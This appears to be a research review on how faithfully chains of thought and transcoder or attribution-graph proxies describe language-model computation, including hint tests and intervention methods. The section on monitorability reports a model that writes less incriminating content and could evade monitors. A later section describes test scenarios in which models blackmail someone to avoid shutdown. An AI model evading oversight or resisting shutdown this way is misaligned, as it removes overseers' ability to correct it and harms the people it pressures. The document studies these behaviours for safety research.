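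A chain that omits a hint can also give the wrong reason for the answer. Suppose a model answers A without the professor's hint and C with it. Its chain argues for C because copper conducts electricity, and doesn't mention the professor. If the model settled on C because of the hint and added the point about copper afterwards, the chain gives the wrong reason. But the hint may have prompted the model to consider copper, and that argument may then have changed its answer. In that case, the chain correctly reports an argument that affected the answer but omits what prompted it. The hint test gives the same score in both cases because the chain never mentions the hint.

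### Whether an omitted hint makes a chain unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that for a chain of thought to explain an answer, its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the text must include the relevant causes. They cite the hint tests as evidence that chains often leave out those causes. They attribute this partly to the fact that a transformer computes along many paths at once, while a text presents one sequence of steps and so captures at most one path. They conclude that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless researchers verify it by other means.

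Zaman and Srivastava accept that the computation is parallel, but use this to defend chains of thought. A short text that compresses a computation spread over many components will leave things out even when everything it states is accurate. On this view, a chain that omits a hint is incomplete, but it takes further evidence to show that it is false. They don't claim that all chains are faithful.

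This dispute is partly about the definition of faithfulness, because Barez and colleagues require completeness and Zaman and Srivastava do not. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues accept that a chain need not correspond one-to-one with the internal computation as long as it gives enough insight for the task.

Lack of space is a weak explanation for leaving the hint out of a chain of thought. A good summary can drop minor details, but the test keeps only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and mentioning the professor takes one short sentence.

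Zaman and Srivastava's experiments address several versions of the objection. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 61% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. They also retrained models to forget individual steps of a chain, and checked whether this changed the answer the model gave without a chain. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains they could test passed. That result depends on how aggressively they retrained the models. In trial runs with Gemma, the share that passed rose from 3% at the lowest setting to 100% at the highest, and they had to choose a setting in between.

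Both experiments are evidence that these chains affect the answer, as is their finding that part of the hint's effect on the answer passes through chains that don't mention it. This doesn't show that the reasons in the text are the model's actual reasons, because a false justification can also influence an answer once the model has written it.

To test for incompleteness more directly, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question. Among the chains that led to the hinted answer, they calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

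faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at k = 16. With the metadata tag and the black squares, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava think this pattern favours incompleteness, meaning that the professor's opinion shapes the reasoning every time but the model only sometimes writes it down.

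Chance would produce much the same pattern. The score can't fall as k grows, because a larger group of chains is at least as likely to include one that mentions the hint. On the larger set of questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of single attempts. If every attempt had that probability, 16 attempts would include at least one mention 95% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava object that under chance the curves for different hints should rise similarly. But Gemma mentioned the metadata tag in only 10 of 2,282 cases, and at that rate 16 attempts would give a score of 7%. In any case, a user normally reads one chain, and a mention in another chain doesn't make that one complete.

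The researchers also decoded the outputs of attention layers while the models wrote chains of thought that never mention the professor. At some positions, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step, the top five candidates included words such as "professor". Information about the hint was therefore available while the model wrote the text. This is equally consistent with the chain of thought being an incomplete report or a rationalisation.

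The reply succeeds against the claim that a missing hint always proves an explanation false. It is much weaker against Barez and colleagues' conclusion, which requires only that a chain can leave out a deciding cause without any sign of it. Zaman and Srivastava's own replication supports that conclusion, since at least 80% of the smaller models' chains didn't mention the hint. The larger models did better on one set of questions, but even in the best case about 65% of their chains still failed. The reply also doesn't address the evidence that doesn't depend on hints, such as the changed facts and the imaginary examination of constraints.

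### Monitorability and the newest models

A safety team may not need a chain of thought to explain the whole computation, as long as it reveals misbehaviour. Monitorability is the property of revealing misbehaviour. A chain that states a plan to cheat but omits nearly everything else explains little, yet it is easier to monitor than one that accurately describes many steps but leaves out the plan. The hint test is closer to a measure of monitorability than of faithfulness, because it checks whether one item of interest appears in the text.

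OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include tests that give the model no incentive to evade monitoring.

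OpenAI notes, however, that the evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is plausible, since a model that can do a task without writing anything down has less need to mention the task in its chain of thought.

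The decline makes a chain with no sign of misbehaviour weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, but it doesn't show how much less faithful Astra's chains became, or whether they became less faithful at all. A model could write less about its misbehaviour and still describe its ordinary reasoning as accurately as before. Arcuschin and colleagues already recommended using chains to identify unreliable outputs, not to certify good ones. A suspicious passage is a reason to investigate even if the rest of the chain is incomplete, but the lack of one is little evidence that the output is good.

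Changes to a model's architecture could make its chain of thought reveal even less. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern over Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The experts worried that other companies would take the technique further, until models did all their reasoning in a form that people can't read. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

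## Proxies that match the output by a different method

A proxy can leave very little out and still describe a method that the original model didn't use. Multiplying 6 by 4 and adding up four 6s both give 24, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell which method produced it.

### A transcoder that memorises

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a very simple case of a proxy that matches the output by a different method. Olah distinguishes between describing what a model's internal vectors contain, as a sparse autoencoder does, and describing how the model computes. A badly chosen set of autoencoder features may be hard to use, but it isn't a description of the computation. A transcoder, however, stands in for an MLP's computation, so it can produce the right outputs by a computation that the MLP never performs.

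The network in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Two neurons per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The training inputs are lists in which each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists recovers these neurons almost perfectly.

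Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), appear again and again, in one experiment 5% of the time. The original network treats p like any other input. The transcoder, however, learned a feature that is active only on p and whose output is p:

contribution = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b).

Its ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they stay inactive on p.

The transcoder memorises p because the sparsity penalty discourages active features. A correct account of p needs three active features, one for each 1, while the memorised version needs only one, so memorising saves two each time p appears. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the degree of memorisation depended on their product.

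Suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2. When the input is p, p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. If the first number in the input is lowered to 0.9, the true output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorised feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) as long as the other features stay inactive. All three of the transcoder's outputs depend on the first input, when only one of them should. An error node for p would not reveal this, because it would be zero.

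The mistake does show up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. At p, for the three numbers that matter, the true table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, while the memorised feature has 1s in all nine places. Olah therefore added another penalty to the transcoder's training:

Jacobian loss = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

In this example the loss is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing full Jacobians for a real model would take a lot of compute, so the method multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the correct loss on average.

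The penalty removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might also match the Jacobian artificially by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian includes small side effects that a good explanation would ignore. He presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. Repeated text is common in real training data, but a language model probably memorises some of it, and where it does, a memorised feature is the correct description.

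### One step in place of two

Separate transcoders are limited in how far their method can differ from the model's, because each has to reproduce the output of a single layer. Olah compares this to sorting programs. If two of them must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers and skip whatever the model computes in between.

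An earlier proposal on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, presented such jumps as an advantage because they shorten the path a researcher has to trace. The jumps are harmless if the layers in between only pass a feature along, but not if those layers use it to compute something new.

In 2026, a group of researchers tested this on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to output 1 when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

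e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoders copied the two-step method. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT had no active features in its second layer, and eight features in its first layer formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final output directly. The other four cancelled the output when a pair matched. In the resulting circuit, e, f, g and h have no outgoing connections.

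Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, so he wanted to see an input on which the CLT gives a wrong output, such as values other than +1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two methods can differ even if they give the same output on every input.

The arithmetic gives some support to that reply. A one-step version could add up the outputs of four features, one for each yes combination, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). (These weights are an illustration, not the ones the CLT learned.) The sum equals i for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions, so testing fractional values in that range would not distinguish the two versions. Larger values can. For example, with a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. Changing an intermediate value can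 also distinguish them. With a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, both versions output 1. Forcing e to 0 then changes the original's output to 0, but the one-step version does not use e and still outputs 1.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this function, and asked whether the missing step was a problem. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original used two steps.

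They also argue that the CLT's training encourages such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty uses the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, and four vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2, not 4. Because the penalty also levels off, a feature that is already clearly active can write to more layers while adding almost nothing to the penalty, whereas a new feature in a later layer adds the full amount. One suggested fix is to use the sum of the vectors' individual lengths instead. Hansen had tried something like this when training CLTs for Qwen 3, an open model, and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The levelling-off may also explain this, since a longer vector hardly raises a penalty already near its maximum. The researchers also suggested letting each feature write only to the next five layers or so, but had not tested it.

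### Signs of skipped steps in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. The same researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the researchers' graphs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all the contribution to the most likely output came from the first two layers when they used a CLT. When they used per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. Different developers had trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, which may explain some of the difference. A CLT that works as intended should also shift features towards early layers, because it represents a repeated feature once, in the layer where the feature first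 appears.

Gemma 2 has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph for this prediction includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they don't seem to be specific to the memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph connects features for individual early tokens almost directly to the answer. The CLT graph therefore suggests that Gemma recites the licence from memory, while the per-layer graph suggests that it also uses ordinary grammar. The intervention supports the per-layer graph, though the researchers concede that the CLT could be right here and that the extra structure could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

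The same question applies to the Copenhagen prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, where the CLT collapses the layer-by-layer exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features into features at one layer that write to all the later ones. This is a fair summary if the original model only carries the two concepts forward. Neither graph can show whether it does, however small its error nodes are. Removing Denmark halfway through the network could test this, since it should weaken Copenhagen in later layers only if the exchange is real.

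### Features that mirror neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how much a transcoder adds to the existing MLP neurons. In each layer, they kept the 32 to 128 most active neurons per token and set the others to zero. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this replacement did badly, with an FVU above 1. After they trained one matrix per layer to correct the output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU.

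The transcoders therefore came closer to the MLP's output vectors, but the neurons came closer to the model's predictions. Adding further corrections to the neurons lowered their FVU without improving the KL divergence, which suggests that part of what a transcoder reconstructs has no effect on the model's predictions. The comparison isn't quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their correction partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas researchers usually train transcoders only to reconstruct outputs with few active features.

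The replacement score is no better a guide. At practical levels of sparsity, graphs built from neurons scored lower than graphs built from Gemma Scope, Google's published transcoders. Keeping every neuron would raise the score to 1 because nothing would be missing, but the graph would be as hard to read as the model itself.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up about 9% of one transcoder's features but 64% of its activations. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers.

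These features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. In one layer, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone did equally well, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. No small set of features can match the full Jacobian, so a score of 0.3 is better than it seems. In late layers, the same number of real neurons scored only 0.1 to 0.2 higher. The 0.05 is a more serious problem, because it means that most of the transcoder's features help reproduce the MLP's output but carry almost no information about how that output would respond to a small change in the input, which is the fault that Olah built into his example.

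A further test was whether features reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random start. This table gives the counts for one type of transcoder, in thousands:

| Features in transcoder | Reappear in second run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

More than 90% of neuron features reappear in the smallest and largest transcoders. Increasing the number of features from 32,000 to a million adds only about 12,000 that reappear, so most of the extra features seem to depend on their random initial values. Many of the features that aren't neuron features also stayed close to those values.

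The paper sometimes overstates this by saying that only neuron features recur. In the largest transcoder above, slightly more than half of the recurring features are not neuron features. In a transcoder that uses JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, about 67,000 features recurred, of which only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 recurring features therefore correspond to no single neuron, and the researchers do not explain them. Most active features in that transcoder had also moved well away from their starting values.

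The other features also have uses. Transcoders were far better than neurons at picking out fixed phrases such as "social security". For 76% of the phrases tested on Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with 0% for neurons. In another case, three neurons that each respond to several things were active for the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner "red" feature. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses that combination.

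The study covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and mainly English text, and it measures responses to very small changes, not to larger interventions. Its evidence on CLTs is even more limited because it comes from only two small ones. In these CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This is consistent with the concern about skipped steps, but a feature that correctly summarised the work of several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

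### Right answers from invalid steps

A chain of thought can also state the right value after steps that don't lead to it, but free text is hard to check automatically. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial grade-school problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained a small model (124 million parameters) on correct worked solutions of up to 15 operations and tested it on harder problems, 4,096 at each level.

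| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid steps | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

The 31.6% is a share of the correct answers. As a share of all the problems at that level, it is 18%.

Of the 750 invalid solutions, 366 have a fault that is visible in the text, usually a step that the program can't parse. A reader can find the faults in the other 384 only by comparing them with the problem. For example, one problem states that each stork has 7 more thalamuses than each owl has organs, but the model added 7 to the number of cells in each owl. Each owl had 0 of both, so the answer was still right.

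Such luck is common in these problems because numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, so unrelated quantities often coincide, and because multiplying by zero cancels earlier mistakes. Equal values or a later multiplication by zero made the answer correct despite the mistake in 353 of the 384 cases. With ordinary numbers, more of these mistakes would presumably have led to wrong answers, so the 31.6% is weak evidence of how often a large model's correct answers come with invalid reasoning. More generally, validity fell much faster than accuracy once the problems were harder than those in training.

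An invalid solution can still be faithful. If the model really added 7 to the owl's cells, the text describes its mistake accurately. Puduppully and colleagues say they don't measure faithfulness.

Another experiment bears more directly on the model's method. In every training problem, the question is about the last quantity in a chain of dependencies. A model that works out which quantities are needed to answer the question would therefore write the same text as one that computes everything up to the end of the chain. The model's solutions almost never contained an unnecessary step, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the problems but asked about a different quantity. The share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led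 towards the quantity in the original question. Most correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so computing to the end of the chain is at most part of the model's method.

Text can also help a model without being a valid solution. The researchers trained another model on solutions whose opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, they had scrambled. It learned to write scrambled openings too, and none of its solutions passed the check. It still got 60% of the hardest problems right. The model trained on intact solutions got 58%, and the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

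### Two accounts of 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study to the work on circuit tracing, presents an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59. The graph has two parallel paths. In one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, which gives a rough estimate. In the other, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5, which gives the last digit. Together, the two paths produce 95.

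When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer in this longer conversation contained the same features as before and showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Haiku's description is partly right, since the last digit comes from 6 + 9 in both accounts.

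Haiku gave this description after its answer, so it is not a chain of thought and could not have influenced the result. If Haiku had written the description first, it could have read the carried 1 from its own text and used it. The example is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own computation afterwards, but much weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

The evidence against Haiku's description comes from the graph, which is also a proxy. An intervention in the original model supports part of that graph. In a journal citation where Haiku has to work out the year from the volume number, the researchers replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last-digit path works as the graph shows. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the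 result doesn't show whether the tens digit comes from a carry or from the rough estimate.

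## Counterfactual intervention as one test for both proxies

To decide between two explanations, such as the graph and the schoolbook method for 36 + 59, researchers need a change that would have different effects depending on which explanation is right. The procedure is the same for a replacement model and a chain of thought. Researchers choose one element of the proxy, such as a feature or a sentence, and use the proxy to predict what should happen if that element changes. They then make the matching change in the original model and compare the result with the prediction.

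One graph of Haiku shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answers "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph is only a hypothesis about how the model reached the answer until someone intervenes. If the question was about the state that contains Dallas and the graph is right, replacing the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature should change the answer to "Sacramento". Similarly, if a chain of thought that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is right, changing "Texas" to "California" in the text should also change the answer to "Sacramento".

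### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a proxy predicts that three changes will move the probability of an answer by −0.5, −0.2 and 0, and that the observed effects are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. One way to score the predictions is

prediction score = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² ÷ Σ observed².

The squared errors add up to 0.06 and the squared effects to 0.29, so the score is 1 − 0.06/0.29, or 0.79. A perfect proxy scores 1, one that always predicts no effect scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Two-thirds of the error comes from the third change, for which the proxy predicted no effect.

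Researchers more often report a Spearman correlation, which checks only whether larger predicted effects go with larger observed ones. The three predictions are in the right order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if every prediction were ten times as large, but the prediction score would fall to about −82.

Either measure also depends on which changes the researchers try. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the rule for choosing interventions as part of the claim under test. A typical rule gives each internal unit a fixed probability of having its value replaced with one from another input. The test is mild at a probability of 10% and much more severe at 50%, so an explanation might pass one version and fail the other.

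### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction is a formal version of the same idea. A simple model is a faithful abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching results. Testing this requires one translation that maps the network's internal state to a state of the simple model, for instance by specifying which internal vector stands for "the state containing Dallas", and another that maps a change in the simple model to a change in the network. If the results don't match, the simple model may be wrong, or the second translation may have altered something else in the network. Ameisen and colleagues describe their replacement model as similar in spirit to causal abstraction, except that earlier methods usually needed a person to specify the task first.

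Causal scrubbing tests whether the details an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. Researchers replace internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and check whether the model behaves as before. If Haiku's last-digit path depends only on the final digits, its values from 26 + 49 should work equally well in 36 + 59. The prediction score doesn't help here, because it is 0 whenever every predicted effect is zero, however small the actual effects are. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after the swap is more informative.

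An ordinary feature experiment can include predictions of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the words "plays" and "sport" and one from the name. When the researchers suppressed the features at the start of either path, the score of "basketball" changed a lot, but the features on the other path changed comparatively little.

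### Making the matching change

Changing a chain of thought is simple because the text is already part of the model's input. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces step k with a statement that contradicts the original, written as do(s_k = s′_k), and then has the model regenerate the remaining steps.

Researchers can't edit a feature directly in the original model, so they have to translate it into a change in the MLP outputs. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and adding its vector at every layer could count the same effect twice, since the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them at those values, and let the model run normally from the end of the range. They call this constrained patching, and it leaves out any knock-on effects within the range. They also keep the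 original attention patterns, so these experiments can't show how a feature affects where the model attends.

Predictions are harder to get from a chain of thought than from a graph. A graph gives a number for every edge, but a person or another model has to work out what a chain of thought implies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important a step appears to a judge with its measured importance, which comes from continuing the chain repeatedly from before and after the step. If 40 of 100 continuations that start before the step reach a certain answer, and 70 of 100 that start after it do, the step's importance is 0.3. The researcher can count either correct answers or answers that match the model's original one, and the second count is the relevant one for faithfulness.

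The result of intervening on a feature may contradict the graph because the intervention was translated incorrectly into the original model, and the result of editing the text may contradict the chain of thought because the reader misjudged what the chain implied.

### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues measured how switching off a feature affects the output and how much it changes later features, relative to their original activations. On 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between those later changes and the influence values in the graphs was 0.72. Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute size of each change, and the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predicted the direction. *DifFRACT* reports comparable agreement from a related test on an image generator.

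A broader experiment made the same change at a single token in both the local replacement model and the original model, then tracked its effects through the layers. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees between the predicted and actual changes. If the error is measured relative to the size of the actual change, it corresponds to a prediction score of 0.6. The paper's detailed results range from about 0.6 to 0.8 in cosine similarity, so 0.8 is at the favourable end.

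The discrepancy grew in later layers. The predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could be far off. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. The original model recomputes the number it divides by, which can limit a growing disturbance, but the local replacement model keeps the old number. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but the largest ones accumulated errors slightly faster than CLTs. Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but they did no better on this test and slightly worse on some measures.

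Interventions are almost certain to confirm some of a graph's predictions. Suppose a feature has an edge of 4.3 to a target feature. Switching off the first feature removes its vector from the MLP output, and the frozen attention patterns carry the change forward. The researchers then read the target's value with the same encoder vector they used to calculate the edge, so the target's input falls by very nearly 4.3 whether or not the original model uses either feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the target's own layer.

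If a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so only the effects on C and the word are evidence for the graph. The correlation of 0.72 presumably includes many pairs of features with strong direct edges, for which some agreement was almost guaranteed.

Another weakness is that researchers often have to exaggerate the interventions to see any effect. They often set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of to zero. In the graph for "DAG", multiplying the feature for saying a word with A in the middle by −1 barely affected the output, so they had to multiply it by −5. One reason is that a single feature usually accounts for only part of a function. The group for A contains one feature, while the group for an initial D contains six. Constrained patching also applies only part of a feature's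 effect, because it stops at a chosen layer. These explanations are reasonable, but adjusting the strength until the output changes no longer tests whether the graph predicts the right size of effect.

### Inserting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a large test of this kind on chains of thought. They used 7,186 problems from seven areas, including mathematics, code and legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking, so that the model continued as if it had written the argument itself. They compared the result with what the model wrote without the argument. They excluded cases in which the argument supported the model's original conclusion, because no change would be expected.

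To count as faithful, a model has to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer must support the same conclusion, or the later part must identify the flaw that made the model change course. This applies both with and without the inserted argument. The argument must also change the conclusion of either the new reasoning or the answer. Suppose that a model originally argued for A and answered A, and that the inserted argument favours B:

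| New reasoning | New answer | Model points out the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports B | B | no | faithful |
| supports B | A | no | unfaithful (inconsistent) |
| supports A | A | no | unfaithful (inconsistent, no change) |
| supports A | A | yes | unfaithful (no change) |

The last row follows from the published formula, but it seems wrong. A model that reads a bad argument, explains what is wrong with it and keeps its original answer is reasoning as it should. Han and colleagues report that inconsistency after the insertion was the main cause of failure and a lack of change was a secondary one, so such cases can't explain most of their result.

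Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By domain, the share was 24% for code, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct an error to finish a calculation or a program, and that the correction often goes unstated, while a legal argument leaves more room to continue from a doubtful premise.

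Size had no consistent effect. The larger of two Qwen3 models was much more faithful (73% against 42%), but the larger of OpenAI's open models was slightly less faithful than the smaller one. Training seemed to matter more. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful cases from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, but the drop makes sense if the training rewards a correct final answer but not the reasoning that leads to it.

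After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness in RFEval was 0.09, which could be chance. Bentham and colleagues had found that accuracy accounted for most of an earlier measure based on whether a chain changed the answer. That objection applies less to RFEval because a model that follows the inserted argument gets the question wrong.

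The researchers also used o3 to judge which answer each part of the text supported, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. It is less clear how the models treated an argument written by another model. OpenAI's open models and Magistral-Small often failed right where the inserted argument ended and their own text began. They may have been bad at responding to a flawed premise, as Han and colleagues suggest, or they may have treated the argument as someone else's. In a version of the test for closed models, which don't allow direct edits to their thinking, the models often attributed the argument to the user.

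### Resampling a step

Instead of writing a replacement, researchers can have the model write one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain of thought just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their answers with those of 100 continuations that include the original sentence:

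importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it).

Suppose a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, but a model that counts four binary digits for each of the five digits gets 20. If 80% of continuations with a certain sentence end in 19 and the rest in 20, while continuations without it are evenly split between the two answers, the sentence's importance is about 0.22.

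The researchers applied this to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt were the most important. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. The two results are compatible because a calculation may give the model what it needs to answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will probably do that calculation anyway.

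*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a test scenario in which four models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some sentences in their chains of thought look like admissions of motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The measured importance of these sentences to whether the models blackmailed was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. Writing out the motive therefore seems to have contributed little to the blackmail, though a concern for survival could still have influenced the models without depending on those sentences.

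### Unnatural edits

An intervention can put a model in a state it would never reach by itself, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. For example, JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so no prompt could set an active feature to −5 times its value.

Macar and colleagues measured the equivalent problem with text. They tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that express doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts into models' chains of thought. Some sentences were handwritten or borrowed from other chains, while others came from resampling the model at the same point until it produced a sentence that expressed the intended idea. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the models blackmailed. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

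The immediate effects on the text differed less. In the blackmail scenario, a change of plan followed 65% of the handwritten sentences and 67% of the resampled ones. Resampled sentences may also differ from handwritten ones in more than naturalness, because the researchers matched them to the intended idea by similarity of meaning, which may not distinguish a passing doubt from a serious one. Even so, a handwritten edit that has no effect is poor evidence that the model ignores its chain of thought.

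### Backup paths and self-repair

A component can affect the answer even if removing it alone changes nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an OR gate, where either of two paths is enough to activate a feature. Removing one path has no effect because the other still works, so only removing both reveals their role. In an AND gate, the feature needs both paths, so removing either one keeps it from activating.

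Researchers can also reverse the test by starting with a corrupted input and restoring one path at a time. This finds both paths into an OR gate, because restoring either one brings the feature back, but misses the paths into an AND gate, because restoring only one does nothing. Chen and colleagues combine the two directions to tell the gates apart, and find that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. Tests that switch off one feature at a time, like those of attribution graphs, can easily miss these backup paths.

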